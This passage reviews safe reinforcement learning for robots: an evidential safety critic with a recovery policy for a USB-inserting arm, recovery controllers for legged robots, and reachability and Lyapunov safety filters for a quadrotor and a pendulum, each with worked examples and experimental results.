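A safety critic, like the Q-functions in *Leave No Trace*, can rate an action as safe even when the action is unlike anything in its training data. *Learning to be Safe* left this problem to future work.

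*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses a critic that estimates both the risk and its own *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. If either is too high, a recovery policy takes over.

Their critic uses a technique from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019). For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers:

- **m** is the predicted risk on a scale without upper or lower limits. A standard function, the sigmoid, converts it to a score between 0 and 1.
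- **ν** represents the amount of evidence behind that prediction.
- **α and β** together describe how much the training targets vary around the prediction.

The epistemic uncertainty is

σ²_epi = β / (ν × (α − 1))

Suppose m = −1.39, which corresponds to a risk of 0.2, and β = 1 and α = 3. The uncertainty is 1/(5 × 2) = 0.1 with strong evidence (ν = 5) and 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5 with weak evidence (ν = 1). For a task in which a real arm plugs in a USB connector, Shithil and Liu set the thresholds at 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. The arm would therefore carry out the action if the evidence were strong, but the recovery policy would take over if it were weak, even though the estimated risk is 0.2 in both cases.

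The training loss includes a penalty for assigning strong evidence to a wrong prediction. The penalty is the size of the error multiplied by 2ν + α, so it shrinks if the prediction improves or ν decreases.

The more common estimate comes from disagreement within an *ensemble* of networks, such as Leave No Trace's 20 Q-functions. SEVI needs only one pass through its critic, which took 2.6 milliseconds on the USB task, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for an ensemble of five critics. The time saved matters little for the USB arm, which chooses an action every 100 milliseconds, but it could matter for a faster robot or a larger network.

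### A recovery policy from human demonstrations

Recovery RL keeps training its recovery policy while the robot works. Shithil and Liu trained theirs in advance and then left it unchanged, because recovery starts close to failure, where experiments on a physical robot are most likely to cause damage.

For the USB task, people recorded 200 demonstrations by steering the arm remotely from near-failure positions back to safer ones. The training method rewards actions with a low predicted risk but also keeps the policy close to what the people did. The recovery policy only has to learn a short corrective movement, which takes fewer demonstrations than learning to insert the connector.

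Unlike Recovery RL, SEVI does not relabel the action after an intervention. It stores the action that the arm carried out and leaves the task policy's learning method unchanged. The task policy starts with 50 successful demonstrations, so it has some useful experience before it explores.

### Three hours of USB practice

In the physical test, a Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. Entering a forbidden area of the board or pressing too hard counted as an unsafe event. Shithil and Liu trained each method from scratch in three sessions of three hours each, then tested each final policy on 50 attempts.

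| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no filter | 56 | 71% |
| SAC, no filter | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Ordinary safety critic, risk only | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

SEVI trains its task policy with SERL, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots. SAC is a general reinforcement learning algorithm. The three methods with a safety critic all used the same recovery policy.

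With SEVI, the arm had an unsafe event every 12 minutes on average, compared with about every five minutes with the ordinary critic and every three with SERL. Replacing the ordinary critic with SEVI's made little difference when only risk could trigger recovery (35 events against 32). Unsafe events dropped much more when uncertainty could also trigger recovery.

Three sessions per method is a small sample, but the reported standard deviations, 4 for SEVI and 3 for the ordinary critic, are low enough that every SEVI session must have had fewer unsafe events than every session with the ordinary critic. If the methods were equally safe, that ordering would arise by chance one time in 20.

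The filter did not slow learning. In one representative pair of sessions, SEVI reached 84% success after 175 minutes, compared with 69% with the ordinary critic. Learning was probably faster in part because an arm that gets out of trouble quickly has more time for useful practice. SEVI also intervened less often as the task policy improved.

A second experiment kept the thresholds and the recovery policy fixed and changed only what could trigger recovery. Adding the uncertainty trigger cut unsafe events from 32 to 16 in the situation where the arm had hit something, and from 33 to 15 in the one where it had got stuck.

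The gains were smaller in simulation. Unsafe events during training fell from 220 with the ordinary critic to 154 with SEVI when the robot had to pull a block from a stack, and from 358 to 310 when it had to carry a nut to a peg. Across all three tasks, SEVI had 31% fewer unsafe events than a version triggered only by uncertainty and 24% fewer than one triggered only by risk.

These counts exclude the failures needed to prepare the filter. Setting the thresholds took 50 failed runs per task, more than three times the 15 unsafe events in an average SEVI session, and training the critic took further failures. A person can supervise staged failures and keep them gentle, so they may do less harm than accidents. Even so, the filter reduces the total number of failures only if the robot trains for long enough. The counts also give a brief entry into a forbidden area the same weight as a push that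 bends the connector.

### What the uncertainty score measures

Several researchers have questioned whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that different values of the four outputs can fit the data equally well. The fit depends on m, on α, and on the squared width of the predicted distribution:

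w² = β(1 + ν) / (να)

Suppose α = 2. With β = 1 and ν = 1, w² is 1. With β = 1.6 and ν = 4, w² is also 1, so the two sets of outputs give identical predictions. But the epistemic uncertainty is 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. With SEVI's threshold of 0.45, only the first case would trigger recovery.

Only the penalty on wrong predictions separates the two, and it always lowers ν. Meinert and colleagues found that ν falls furthest where the network makes large errors early in training. The uncertainty score therefore reflects how slowly the network learned each region. Slow learning often coincides with a lack of data, which may be why the method works in practice.

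In their test, a network learned a curve from 1,000 noisy points. It correctly gave high uncertainty outside the range of the data. But the standard formula for estimating the noise in the data gave at most about 0.7, although the true standard deviation was 3. They concluded that the method is a heuristic and that only relative changes in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise describe the measure as relative rather than absolute. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites Meinert and colleagues' work as a sign that the method's success is probably a by-product of how the network trains. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), true epistemic uncertainty should disappear with unlimited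 data, but the estimated uncertainty may not.

SEVI uses the same formula and essentially the same training objective, so the criticism applies to it too. The best defence is that a filter only needs the score to be higher in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Shithil and Liu tested this in a narrow gap between two ports, where the arm tended to get stuck. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of failures there and tested them on 50 others. Critics trained on more recordings had lower uncertainty.

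This shows that the score responds to data, but a filter also needs a fixed threshold. Shithil and Liu chose an uncertainty threshold of 0.45 for their critic and validation runs, and the value has no meaning outside them. They report that changing both thresholds by 20% changed final success on the USB task by less than 5%, but the number of unsafe events could be more sensitive.

### Distractor objects and rearranged cables

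Shithil and Liu also tested whether the critics could tell which runs were unsafe after the scene around the USB port changed. They added unfamiliar objects, rearranged the cables and altered the visual layout.

| Critic | Unsafe runs detected: familiar scene | Unsafe runs detected: changed scene | Safe runs cleared: familiar scene | Safe runs cleared: changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | 58% | 51% | 81% | 65% |
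| Ensemble of five | 82% | 43% | 75% | 85% |
| SEVI | 82% | 57% | 86% | 91% |

In the changed scene, SEVI detected more unsafe runs than any other method tested, but its lead over the ordinary critic shrank to six percentage points, from 24 in the familiar scene. It missed 43% of unsafe runs, up from 18%. Its advantage was larger on false alarms, which it raised on 9% of safe runs, compared with 35% for the ordinary critic.

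The researchers ran these tests separately from the three-hour training sessions, which all used the same task set-up, so the drop from 35 unsafe events to 15 applies to learning in a familiar scene. No comparable count exists for a robot that learns with SEVI after the scene has changed, and the lower detection rate suggests that the benefit would be smaller.

SEVI's critic produced fewer alarms in the changed scene than in the familiar one, for safe and unsafe runs alike, although an uncertainty trigger should produce more in an unfamiliar scene. The changed scene was clearly unfamiliar by another measure: the distance between the critic's internal features and their average in training was about 1.2 in familiar runs and above 8.5 in changed ones. If the detection test used the same either-or rule as training, the uncertainty must have stayed below its threshold throughout 91% of the safe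 runs in the changed scene. Raising no alarm was right for those runs, because a stray object on the table need not be dangerous, but it means that low uncertainty did not show that the scene was familiar.

The detection results also don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty trigger. In the changed scene, SEVI's critic raised no alarm in 64% of safe runs with only the risk trigger, compared with 91% with both. If everything else stays the same, adding a second trigger can't reduce the number of alarms, so something else must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the risk threshold. The USB training experiment with fixed thresholds is better evidence that the uncertainty trigger helps.

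In the simulated block task, a new camera angle and a shifted stack reduced SEVI's detection of unsafe runs from 92% to 73%, and the ordinary critic's from 77% to 61%. Unlike MESA's tests, none of these changed the dynamics. A worn gripper might look the same on camera, so SEVI's uncertainty could stay low even though the arm's movements no longer had their usual results. The arm's force sensors might detect the difference, but only after contact.

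### When the recovery policy is on unfamiliar ground too

A high uncertainty score means the robot's risk estimate may be wrong. Handing control to the recovery policy reduces the danger only if that policy is less likely to cause a violation than the action it replaces.

Suppose the recovery policy fails 30% of the time from a given position. If the proposed action has a 70% chance of causing a violation, switching to the recovery policy cuts the risk by more than half. But an uncertain action may have a true risk of only 10%, in which case switching triples the risk. The uncertainty trigger therefore needs a more reliable recovery policy than the risk trigger does.

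Unfortunately, it also hands over control where the recovery policy is least likely to be reliable. SEVI's 200 demonstrations started near known kinds of failure, such as the arm getting stuck between two ports. A position that is new to the critic may also be new to the recovery policy. In the USB experiments, the researchers had prepared a recovery for both situations they tested, so the good results don't show what would happen in an unfamiliar position.

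The recovery policy's reward adds to the problem because it depends only on the critic's predicted risk, which may be unreliable in an unfamiliar position. If the prediction is wrongly low, the recovery policy gets almost the full reward for staying where it is. It gets no extra reward for returning to familiar ground, although its training to imitate people may still lead it there. Shithil and Liu deliberately left uncertainty out of the reward to keep the decision to intervene separate from the choice of movement.

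A robot arm often has a simpler fallback, which is to stop and call a person. This works if the arm isn't already pressing on something or holding an object that could fall. A walking robot that is losing its balance can't stop and wait, so its recovery policy has to work from whatever position it is in.

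## Legged robots: recovery controllers that prevent falls and sometimes fail

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, taught a real four-legged robot new ways of walking while trying to prevent every fall. Like Recovery RL, their method switches between two policies, but it uses fixed limits on posture and speed, rather than a learned safety critic, to determine when to switch. The *learner policy* practises the new gait.

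### When recovery starts and when it ends

Yang and colleagues call the states in which recovery takes over the *safety trigger set*. Their robot was a Unitree A1, which weighs 12.7 kilograms. Recovery starts if any of the following is true:

- The body is lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30.
- It has rolled or pitched by more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees).
- It is moving sideways at more than 0.5 metres per second.
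- It is rolling at more than 0.5 radians per second.

These limits draw on capturability theory, which studies whether a robot can still step its way to a standstill. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance*, extended the theory from two-legged to four-legged robots. Its central idea is the *capture point*, the spot where a foot must land for the robot to come to rest. If the robot is treated as an inverted pendulum with speed v and height z, the capture point lies this far from the body in the direction of motion:

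v × √(z/g)

Here g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a body 0.25 metres high moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 0.08 metres to the side. Yang and colleagues started with limits that kept the A1's capture point within 0.1 metres. They then ran a random policy on the real robot and adjusted the limits to prevent falls.

Recovery continues until an approximate model of the robot predicts that the learner can act for w steps without the robot re-entering the trigger set. If the learner got control back as soon as the robot left the set, it might steer the robot straight back in. In simulation, w was normally 10 steps, or 0.16 seconds.

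Raising w from 0 to 20, so that the robot looked further ahead, cut falls from 551 to 204 on *catwalk*, a simulated task in which the robot walks with its feet close together. The robot used the recovery policy almost twice as often, and its reward dropped by about 5%.

The real robot could not compute these predictions fast enough, so each recovery ran for one second. The hardware experiments therefore tested the trigger set but not the prediction step. On hardware, the researchers also replaced the neural network recovery policy with a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead with a physical model. They had tuned the controller in simulation, and it worked better on the real robot than the network did.

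### Falls on the real robot

| Task | Practice time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Up to four hops, compared with two before practice |

Yang (2022) gives the exact count of four falls in the blog post *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, which compares the recovery policy to training wheels. The robot learned the first two tasks from scratch but started the third with a policy trained in simulation.

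On the efficient-walking task, the recovery controller's share of steps dropped from 20% to nearly zero. In two-leg balance it dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the learner controlled about a third of the steps at the end. The robot still fell about once every seven minutes.

The two tasks without falls lasted 74 minutes in total, which is too short to show that falls are very rare. A robot that fell every 25 minutes on average would have a 5% chance of going 74 minutes without a fall.

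Yang and colleagues give no hardware fall counts for methods without a recovery policy. They say these methods could not collect the ten runs needed for one update without falling. Neither the new method nor Recovery RL had any falls in the first round of catwalk practice, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps under Recovery RL and 6.8% under the new method. Recovery RL's critic was so cautious that the learner got little practice.

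Switching to the recovery policy can itself unbalance the robot. In simulation, 9.5% of practice runs ended in a fall when the robot was learning to pace (moving both legs on the same side together), compared with 2.5% when it was learning the catwalk gait. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the sudden change of gait when the recovery policy took over, which made the robot wobble. They also say recovery occasionally failed because of flaws in the recovery policy or the trigger set.

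### SafeExplorer: a safe region that widens

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) studied how a learner should treat the steps during which another controller was in charge. They used only simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.

The learner has control only in a *safe region* around a normal standing posture. For the Go1, the distance from that posture is

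D = √((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

with the height z in metres and the angles in radians. Recovery starts when D exceeds a radius d, which grows steadily during training from 0.05 to about 0.20. At first a tilt of 3 degrees is enough to trigger recovery, but by the end the robot can tilt by 11 degrees.

The recovery controller is a neural network that the researchers had already trained to make the robot stand still from random starting poses. They froze it, so it does not learn alongside the main policy. When it has brought the robot back inside the region, the main policy takes over again.

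Because D combines height and tilt in one distance, some falls may not trigger recovery. The Go1 simulation counts a fall when the body drops below 0.22 metres, which is only 0.08 metres below its standing height. If the body sinks without tilting, D is only 0.08 at that point. The radius passes 0.08 about a fifth of the way through training, and after that such a fall would not trigger recovery.

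Daneshmand and colleagues found this problem in a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D. With the original distance formula, 61% of falls happened in episodes where recovery never started. They rescaled height and tilt so that each reached 1 at the point of falling. With a tight radius, the robot then fell about a quarter as often as with no recovery controller, but earned 25% less reward.

### Why a second controller biases the learning

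SafeExplorer is based on PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from its own recent actions. PPO makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected, and less likely if it leads to less. This works only if the policy being updated chose the action.

Suppose the robot is tipping over and the recovery controller always steps right, while the learner would have stepped left or right with equal probability. The step right earns 5 more reward than expected. If PPO treats that step as the learner's own, it makes the learner more likely to step right. But the correct update from this step is zero, because the recovery controller always chooses the action in this state, whatever the learner's probabilities are. Since one network controls the robot in every state, the mistaken update can also change how the robot walks inside the safe region.

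The usual correction multiplies each step by the ratio of the learner's probability of taking the action to the recovery controller's probability of taking it. A controller that always picks the same action in a given state has no probability density over a continuous range of actions, so the ratio is undefined.

Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the ratio by counting only the learner's own steps. The probability of a whole run τ is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, the learner's actions, the recovery controller's actions and the robot's physical responses. Changing the learner's parameters θ directly changes only the factors for its own actions. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change θ to increase the expected total reward J, is therefore

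∇J(θ) = E[ r(τ) × Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ], summed over steps t with s_t in the safe region

Here r(τ) is the total reward of the run, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the learner takes action a_t in state s_t. The update makes each of the learner's actions more or less likely depending on r(τ). It doesn't adjust the recovery controller's actions, but their consequences still affect r(τ). If the learner leans too far and the recovery controller fails to prevent a fall, the low total reward makes the learner less likely to lean that far again.

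The proof requires that the recovery controller not depend on θ and that the switch depend only on the state. It therefore does not cover filters that check each proposed action, such as the one in Recovery RL. J is the reward from both controllers together, so the formula does not directly optimise how well the learner would perform alone.

Like Recovery RL, Yang and colleagues' method stores the action the learner proposed, and it also subtracts 1 from the reward. Daneshmand and colleagues consider this relabelling a source of bias in PPO. In the basic gradient formula, however, a proposal that does not affect the outcome contributes zero on average, so the relabelled steps mainly add noise. The argument for bias is stronger when PPO learns from the recovery controller's own actions.

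### Fewer falls in simulation

SafeExplorer makes two further changes to PPO. When recovery starts, it bases the estimated value of that state on how the rescue ended. It also trains the learner to imitate the recovery controller, but only on successful rescues. The table shows average falls over ten training runs with different random seeds.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including falls while training the recovery controller |
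|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three robots. The larger reductions apply if a recovery controller already exists. Training one for Ant took 17,723 falls, about 20 times as many as SafeExplorer itself. Those falls could happen in simulation or in a protective rig, and several later training runs could reuse the controller.

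The remaining falls would still be a serious problem for a physical robot. The Go1's training corresponds to 44 hours of movement, so 830 falls is about one every three minutes, compared with one every nine seconds with PPO.

Removing the bias by counting only the learner's steps did not reliably reduce falls. Without the other two changes, Ant fell about 50,000 times, compared with about 4,500 for a version that kept the recovery steps in the update. Falls also increased on HalfCheetah, but on the Go1 they dropped from 2,844 to 972. The increases probably occurred because the corrected gradient gives the learner no direct information about how to act during a rescue. On Ant, imitating successful rescues made the biggest difference.

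### When one rescue in eleven fails

Ant's recovery controller was the least reliable of the three. Its training had penalised strong motor commands, which Daneshmand and colleagues think left it unable to make the forceful corrections that Ant needs. They replayed the recovery from all 16,366 states in which the learner had left the safe region during one SafeExplorer run, and 8.7% of the attempts ended in a fall. The failure rate was 0.2% for HalfCheetah and at most 3% for the Go1.

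At Ant's rate, each rescue has a 91.3% chance of succeeding. If failures are independent, the chance that ten rescues in a row succeed is 0.913^10, or about 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of at least one fall. The same calculation gives 26% for the Go1 and 2% for HalfCheetah.

The rescues are probably not independent, because a learner may keep returning to the same awkward posture. If failures cluster, the chance of at least one fall in ten rescues is lower than 60%, but a robot that has fallen once is more likely to fall again soon.

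The failure rate also depends on the learner. When the learner did not imitate successful rescues, 29.6% of rescues failed, even with the same recovery controller. That learner also left the safe region more than twice as often. Multiplying its failure rate by the number of times it left the region gives about 10,400 failed rescues, compared with 1,400 for SafeExplorer. A good learner leaves the safe region less often, and when it does leave, the robot is more often in a position from which the controller can recover.

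SafeExplorer reached the researchers' success threshold of 2,250 reward on Ant in all ten runs, while none of the five comparison methods reached it in any run. Versions of Recovery RL and of Yang and colleagues' method, two of the five, fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, even more often than PPO. Both used SafeExplorer's safe region instead of their own switching rules, so the result does not show how the original methods would have performed.

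CPO has no recovery controller and instead limits the expected number of falls. The Ant robot fell 838 times with CPO, about as often as with SafeExplorer, and earned less than half as much reward. The Go1 fell more often with CPO than with PPO.

A bad enough recovery controller is worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues tested three controllers on Walker2D with the same safe region. They first measured each controller's *catch rate*, the share of near-falls in which it kept the robot from falling. Without a controller's help, the robot would have fallen in about nine out of ten of these near-falls.

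| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

A recovery controller that caught 72% of near-falls still tripled the number of falls, because the learner hardly learned to walk and kept needing to be rescued. If each rescue has a 28% chance of failing, the robot falls after fewer than four rescue attempts on average. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the controller's catch rate before the learner starts training, because it predicted the outcome better than the reward the controller had earned in its own training.

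### When the floor, the load or the motors change

In both methods, a designer decides which postures count as safe. Yang and colleagues tuned their limits on one robot, and Daneshmand and colleagues chose a formula and a maximum radius for each simulated robot. Neither team changed the floor, the load or the motor strength to see whether the safe region still worked. The closest test added random noise to every motor command while HalfCheetah was training. Falls rose from 164 without noise to 388 with moderate noise and 1,659 with strong noise. The noise was present from the start, so the test doesn't show how the method handles a sudden change.

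Yang argues that explicit rules are less sensitive to distribution shift than neural networks. The rules do remain predictable in unfamiliar states, since a 15-degree limit stays the same on any surface. But a robot that can recover from 15 degrees on a dry floor may not be able to on ice.

The inverted-pendulum model gives a rough idea of how much the limits might have to change. At the A1's sideways speed limit, the foot has to land 0.08 metres to the side of a body 0.25 metres high. The sideways force on the foot is then 0.32 times the vertical force (0.08/0.25), so the foot slips if the floor's friction coefficient is below 0.32.

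*Around the World* (2026) describes tests of a 270-gram walking robot on surfaces with friction coefficients from 0.3 for fibreboard to 0.7 for rubber. By the pendulum estimate, the A1's limit of 0.5 metres per second is safe on rubber but slightly too high on fibreboard. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, the limit would have to drop to about 0.3 metres per second. Otherwise, recovery would start too late at speeds between 0.3 and 0.5. The true figures will differ because a real robot with four feet on the ground has more ways to recover than a pendulum.

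Most other evidence on how terrain affects recovery comes from robots getting up after a fall, which is a different task from preventing one. In *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) tested a real four-legged robot more than 100 times, and it got up in over 97% of cases. Success varied with terrain in *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024), from 98% on slopes to 76% on stairs and 64% on beams. In *Learning to Recover* (2025), success dropped significantly on uneven ground that was not included in training, and the robot often fell again while getting up, especially on stairs.

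In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026), a wheeled two-legged robot got up in all 15 trials on grass, a slope and stairs, though a robot that succeeds 82% of the time would also do that in about one set of 15 trials out of 20. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot completed every outdoor trial, including those on sand and ice, without an unexpected stop.

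The effect of a load also depends on the controller. In *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control and Gait* (2025), an off-centre load of 2.5 kilograms made a robot drift to the left unless its controller adapted while walking. The learned controller in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) walked about as well with a 10-kilogram load as without it, although its training had never included such a load. With the same load, an older controller could no longer climb any step.

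Fixed limits can also keep a robot from learning when it carries a load. If a heavy load made the A1 sag to 19 centimetres, the robot would be in the trigger set all the time. The recovery policy would keep taking over even if the robot was stable, and the learner would get almost no practice.

Weaker motors would make rescues less likely to succeed without changing the posture measurements. Ant's recovery controller may have failed for a similar reason. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute its failure to not being able to push hard enough.

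After any of these changes, a designer could measure the catch rate again and adjust the limits. On a real robot, this would cause more falls, as would making the recordings for MESA. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) instead proposes a filter that adapts to uncertain dynamics while a four-legged robot is operating.

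## A quadrotor that rechecks its safe region when the wind changes

Yang and colleagues used the same posture limits for the A1 whatever it was walking on. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) computed a robot's limits from a model of its motion and kept checking that model against new measurements. Their robot was a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, learning to follow a target height close to the ground.

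### The smallest future margin

Reachability analysis, the method behind Derajić's distinction between clearance and recoverability, calculates the smallest clearance the robot will have at any later time. The calculation assumes the best possible control and the most harmful *disturbance* within a set bound. A disturbance is any acceleration that the model leaves out, such as a push from the wind. The value of a state x is

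V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of [ the smallest l(x_t) at any time t ≥ 0 ]

Here x_t is the state t seconds later, and l is the clearance, which is negative inside a forbidden region. The *safe set* is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. From any of these states, some controller can keep the robot out of forbidden regions forever, as long as the disturbance stays within its bound.

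For a falling quadrotor, this works like the car's clearance minus its stopping distance. Suppose the quadrotor is at height h and falling at speed v. Full thrust can slow it at a rate a, and the disturbance can take away up to D of that. Ignoring the ceiling,

V = h − v² / (2(a − D))

With a = 6 and D = 1.5 metres per second squared, a quadrotor falling at 3 metres per second needs 9/(2 × 4.5) = 1 metre to stop, so its value is 0.2 at a height of 1.2 metres and −0.1 at 0.9 metres. With no disturbance, it would need only 0.75 metres and would be safe at both heights.

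A robot moves continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the edge, where V = 0. The filter therefore doesn't override the learner while V is positive. At the edge, it applies the action that does most to raise V under the worst disturbance. For the falling quadrotor, that action is full thrust. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the learner does inside the set, so the filter works with any learning algorithm.

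A computer calculates V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, a grid over height and speed needs 10,000 points, but a grid over six dimensions would need a trillion. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) later made updates at least ten times faster and used them on a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state.

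### A disturbance bound from flight data

Setting D too large shrinks the safe set and leaves the learner little room to explore, but setting it too small makes the guarantee false. Fisac and colleagues start with a cautious bound, then replace it with one estimated by a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model SafeMDP used for terrain.

Each measurement of the disturbance is the observed acceleration minus the acceleration the model predicted. If the model predicts an upward acceleration of 1.0 metres per second squared and the motion-capture cameras show 0.7, the disturbance in that state is −0.3. From many such measurements, the Gaussian process produces an estimate d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state. The bound is the range

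d̄(x) ± z × σ(x)

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% range. With d̄ = −0.3 and σ = 0.2, the disturbance should lie between −0.69 and 0.09. The range is usually narrow where the quadrotor has flown often and wide elsewhere.

The 95% applies to each state separately, but the safety guarantee holds only if the range is right everywhere along the edge of the safe set. If the edge had 20 stretches with independent errors, the chance that all 20 ranges were right would be only 36%. Errors in neighbouring states tend to occur together, so the real chance is probably higher, but it can't exceed 95%.

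### Checking the bound in flight

Recomputing the safe set typically takes seconds or minutes, and a quadrotor can crash sooner, so Fisac and colleagues added a faster check. After new measurements, the program calculates the probability λ(x) that the disturbance in the current state is still within the range used to compute the safe set.

This probability starts at 95%. If new measurements move the estimate in the example from −0.3 to −0.6 and σ stays the same, λ drops to 68%. When λ falls below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the quadrotor is well inside the safe set.

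The safe controller then steers towards states with higher V. This can help even though V came from the bound that is now in doubt, because Fisac and colleagues proved that the bound doesn't have to be right everywhere. The contours of V are nested, with V = 0 on the outside. If the bound holds all along any one contour between the robot and that outer edge, the safe controller can keep the robot inside that contour. Moving to a higher V puts more contours between the robot and the danger.

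Ideally, the check would calculate the probability that at least one entire contour is sound. The numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 points together, so the flights used λ at the current state alone. This gives a weaker, local guarantee that the safe controller keeps V from falling at that moment with probability at least λ.

### Flights with and without a fan

In the experiments, the quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. An on-board controller handled sideways movement, so the safe set needed only two dimensions, height and vertical speed.

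One flight tested the basic filter, with a fixed bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared and no online check. The learner began in mid-air with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The filter then kept intervening, which slowed learning because the learner got little information about its own commands while the filter overrode them. After about 40 seconds the learner got the quadrotor to climb towards its target height. By 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following the target, and it never crashed during the flight.

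Another flight tested how the program updated the bound. After 10 seconds, the program built a new bound from the flight data and took about two seconds to compute a new safe set. This set was too large because it was based on so little data. The measured disturbances soon came close to the new bound, λ fell, and the safe controller repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground. An update based on 20 seconds of data produced a third set, larger than the first but smaller than the second. The learner could then fly low again, and the check triggered no further interventions. Throughout the flight, the quadrotor stayed within the final safe set.

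The wind test used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 metres per second squared. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground that blew at the quadrotor from the side. They had angled it slightly upward, so its effect was strongest near the floor. Holding position against the wind used some of the motors' effort, and this affected the vertical motion like an extra force.

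Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the safe controller took over near the floor and kept the quadrotor out of the windy region for the rest of the flight. The program did not recompute the safe set in this test, so the quadrotor did not learn to fly in the wind.

The evidence on wind comes from two flights, one with the check and one without. The quadrotor without the check kept flying after it hit the ground, so the failures were reversible for this vehicle at these speeds.

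### Growing a region from a small safe start

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start with a small region they know is safe and enlarge it as they collect data. They count a state as safe if the current policy will bring the system back to a goal, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The set of these states is the policy's *region of attraction*.

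The algorithm certifies the region with a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system can often be used as v. If every step from a state with v ≤ c lowers v, a system that starts in that region stays there and ends up at the goal. A Gaussian process gives a range for the next state, and the algorithm certifies a state only if v would fall even in the worst case within that range.

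Suppose x is the distance from the goal and v = x². From x = 1, the model predicts a next state of 0.8 ± 0.1. The new v is at most 0.9² = 0.81, which is less than 1, so the state passes. From x = 2, where there is less data, the model predicts 1.6 ± 0.5. The new v could be as high as 2.1² = 4.41, which is more than 4, so the state fails. If more measurements narrow the range to ±0.2, the new v is at most 1.8² = 3.24 and the state passes. Once every state up to x = 2 passes, the region extends that far.

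To get those measurements, the algorithm considers the actions that should keep the system inside the certified region and selects the one whose result is most uncertain. From there, the current policy can bring the system back.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. Their initial model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy based on it was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements the certified region was much larger and still lay within the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But the confidence ranges in the proof were too wide for efficient learning, so the experiment used a fixed multiplier of 2. With that multiplier, the certificate holds with high probability at each state, but not for the whole region at once. Fisac and colleagues' 95% ranges have the same limitation.

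When data are contradictory, Fisac and colleagues' check can mark a state inside the safe set as no longer trusted. Berkenkamp and colleagues' proof combines each new range with all the earlier ones, so an action that has passed once can never fail later. This does no harm as long as the pendulum stays the same, but if somebody added a weight to it, actions certified earlier would still count as safe even if they no longer were.

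### What the guarantees assume

Both methods need a safe starting point. Fisac and colleagues' method needs an initial bound that is wide enough and a quadrotor that starts inside the resulting set, while Berkenkamp and colleagues' method needs a policy that already works near the goal.

Both also assume smooth dynamics, meaning that a small change in the state can change the result only by a limited amount. This assumption fails when a rotor clips a wall. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that safe learning is impossible without some assumption of this kind, because the robot could not use what it learns in one state to predict what happens in nearby states.

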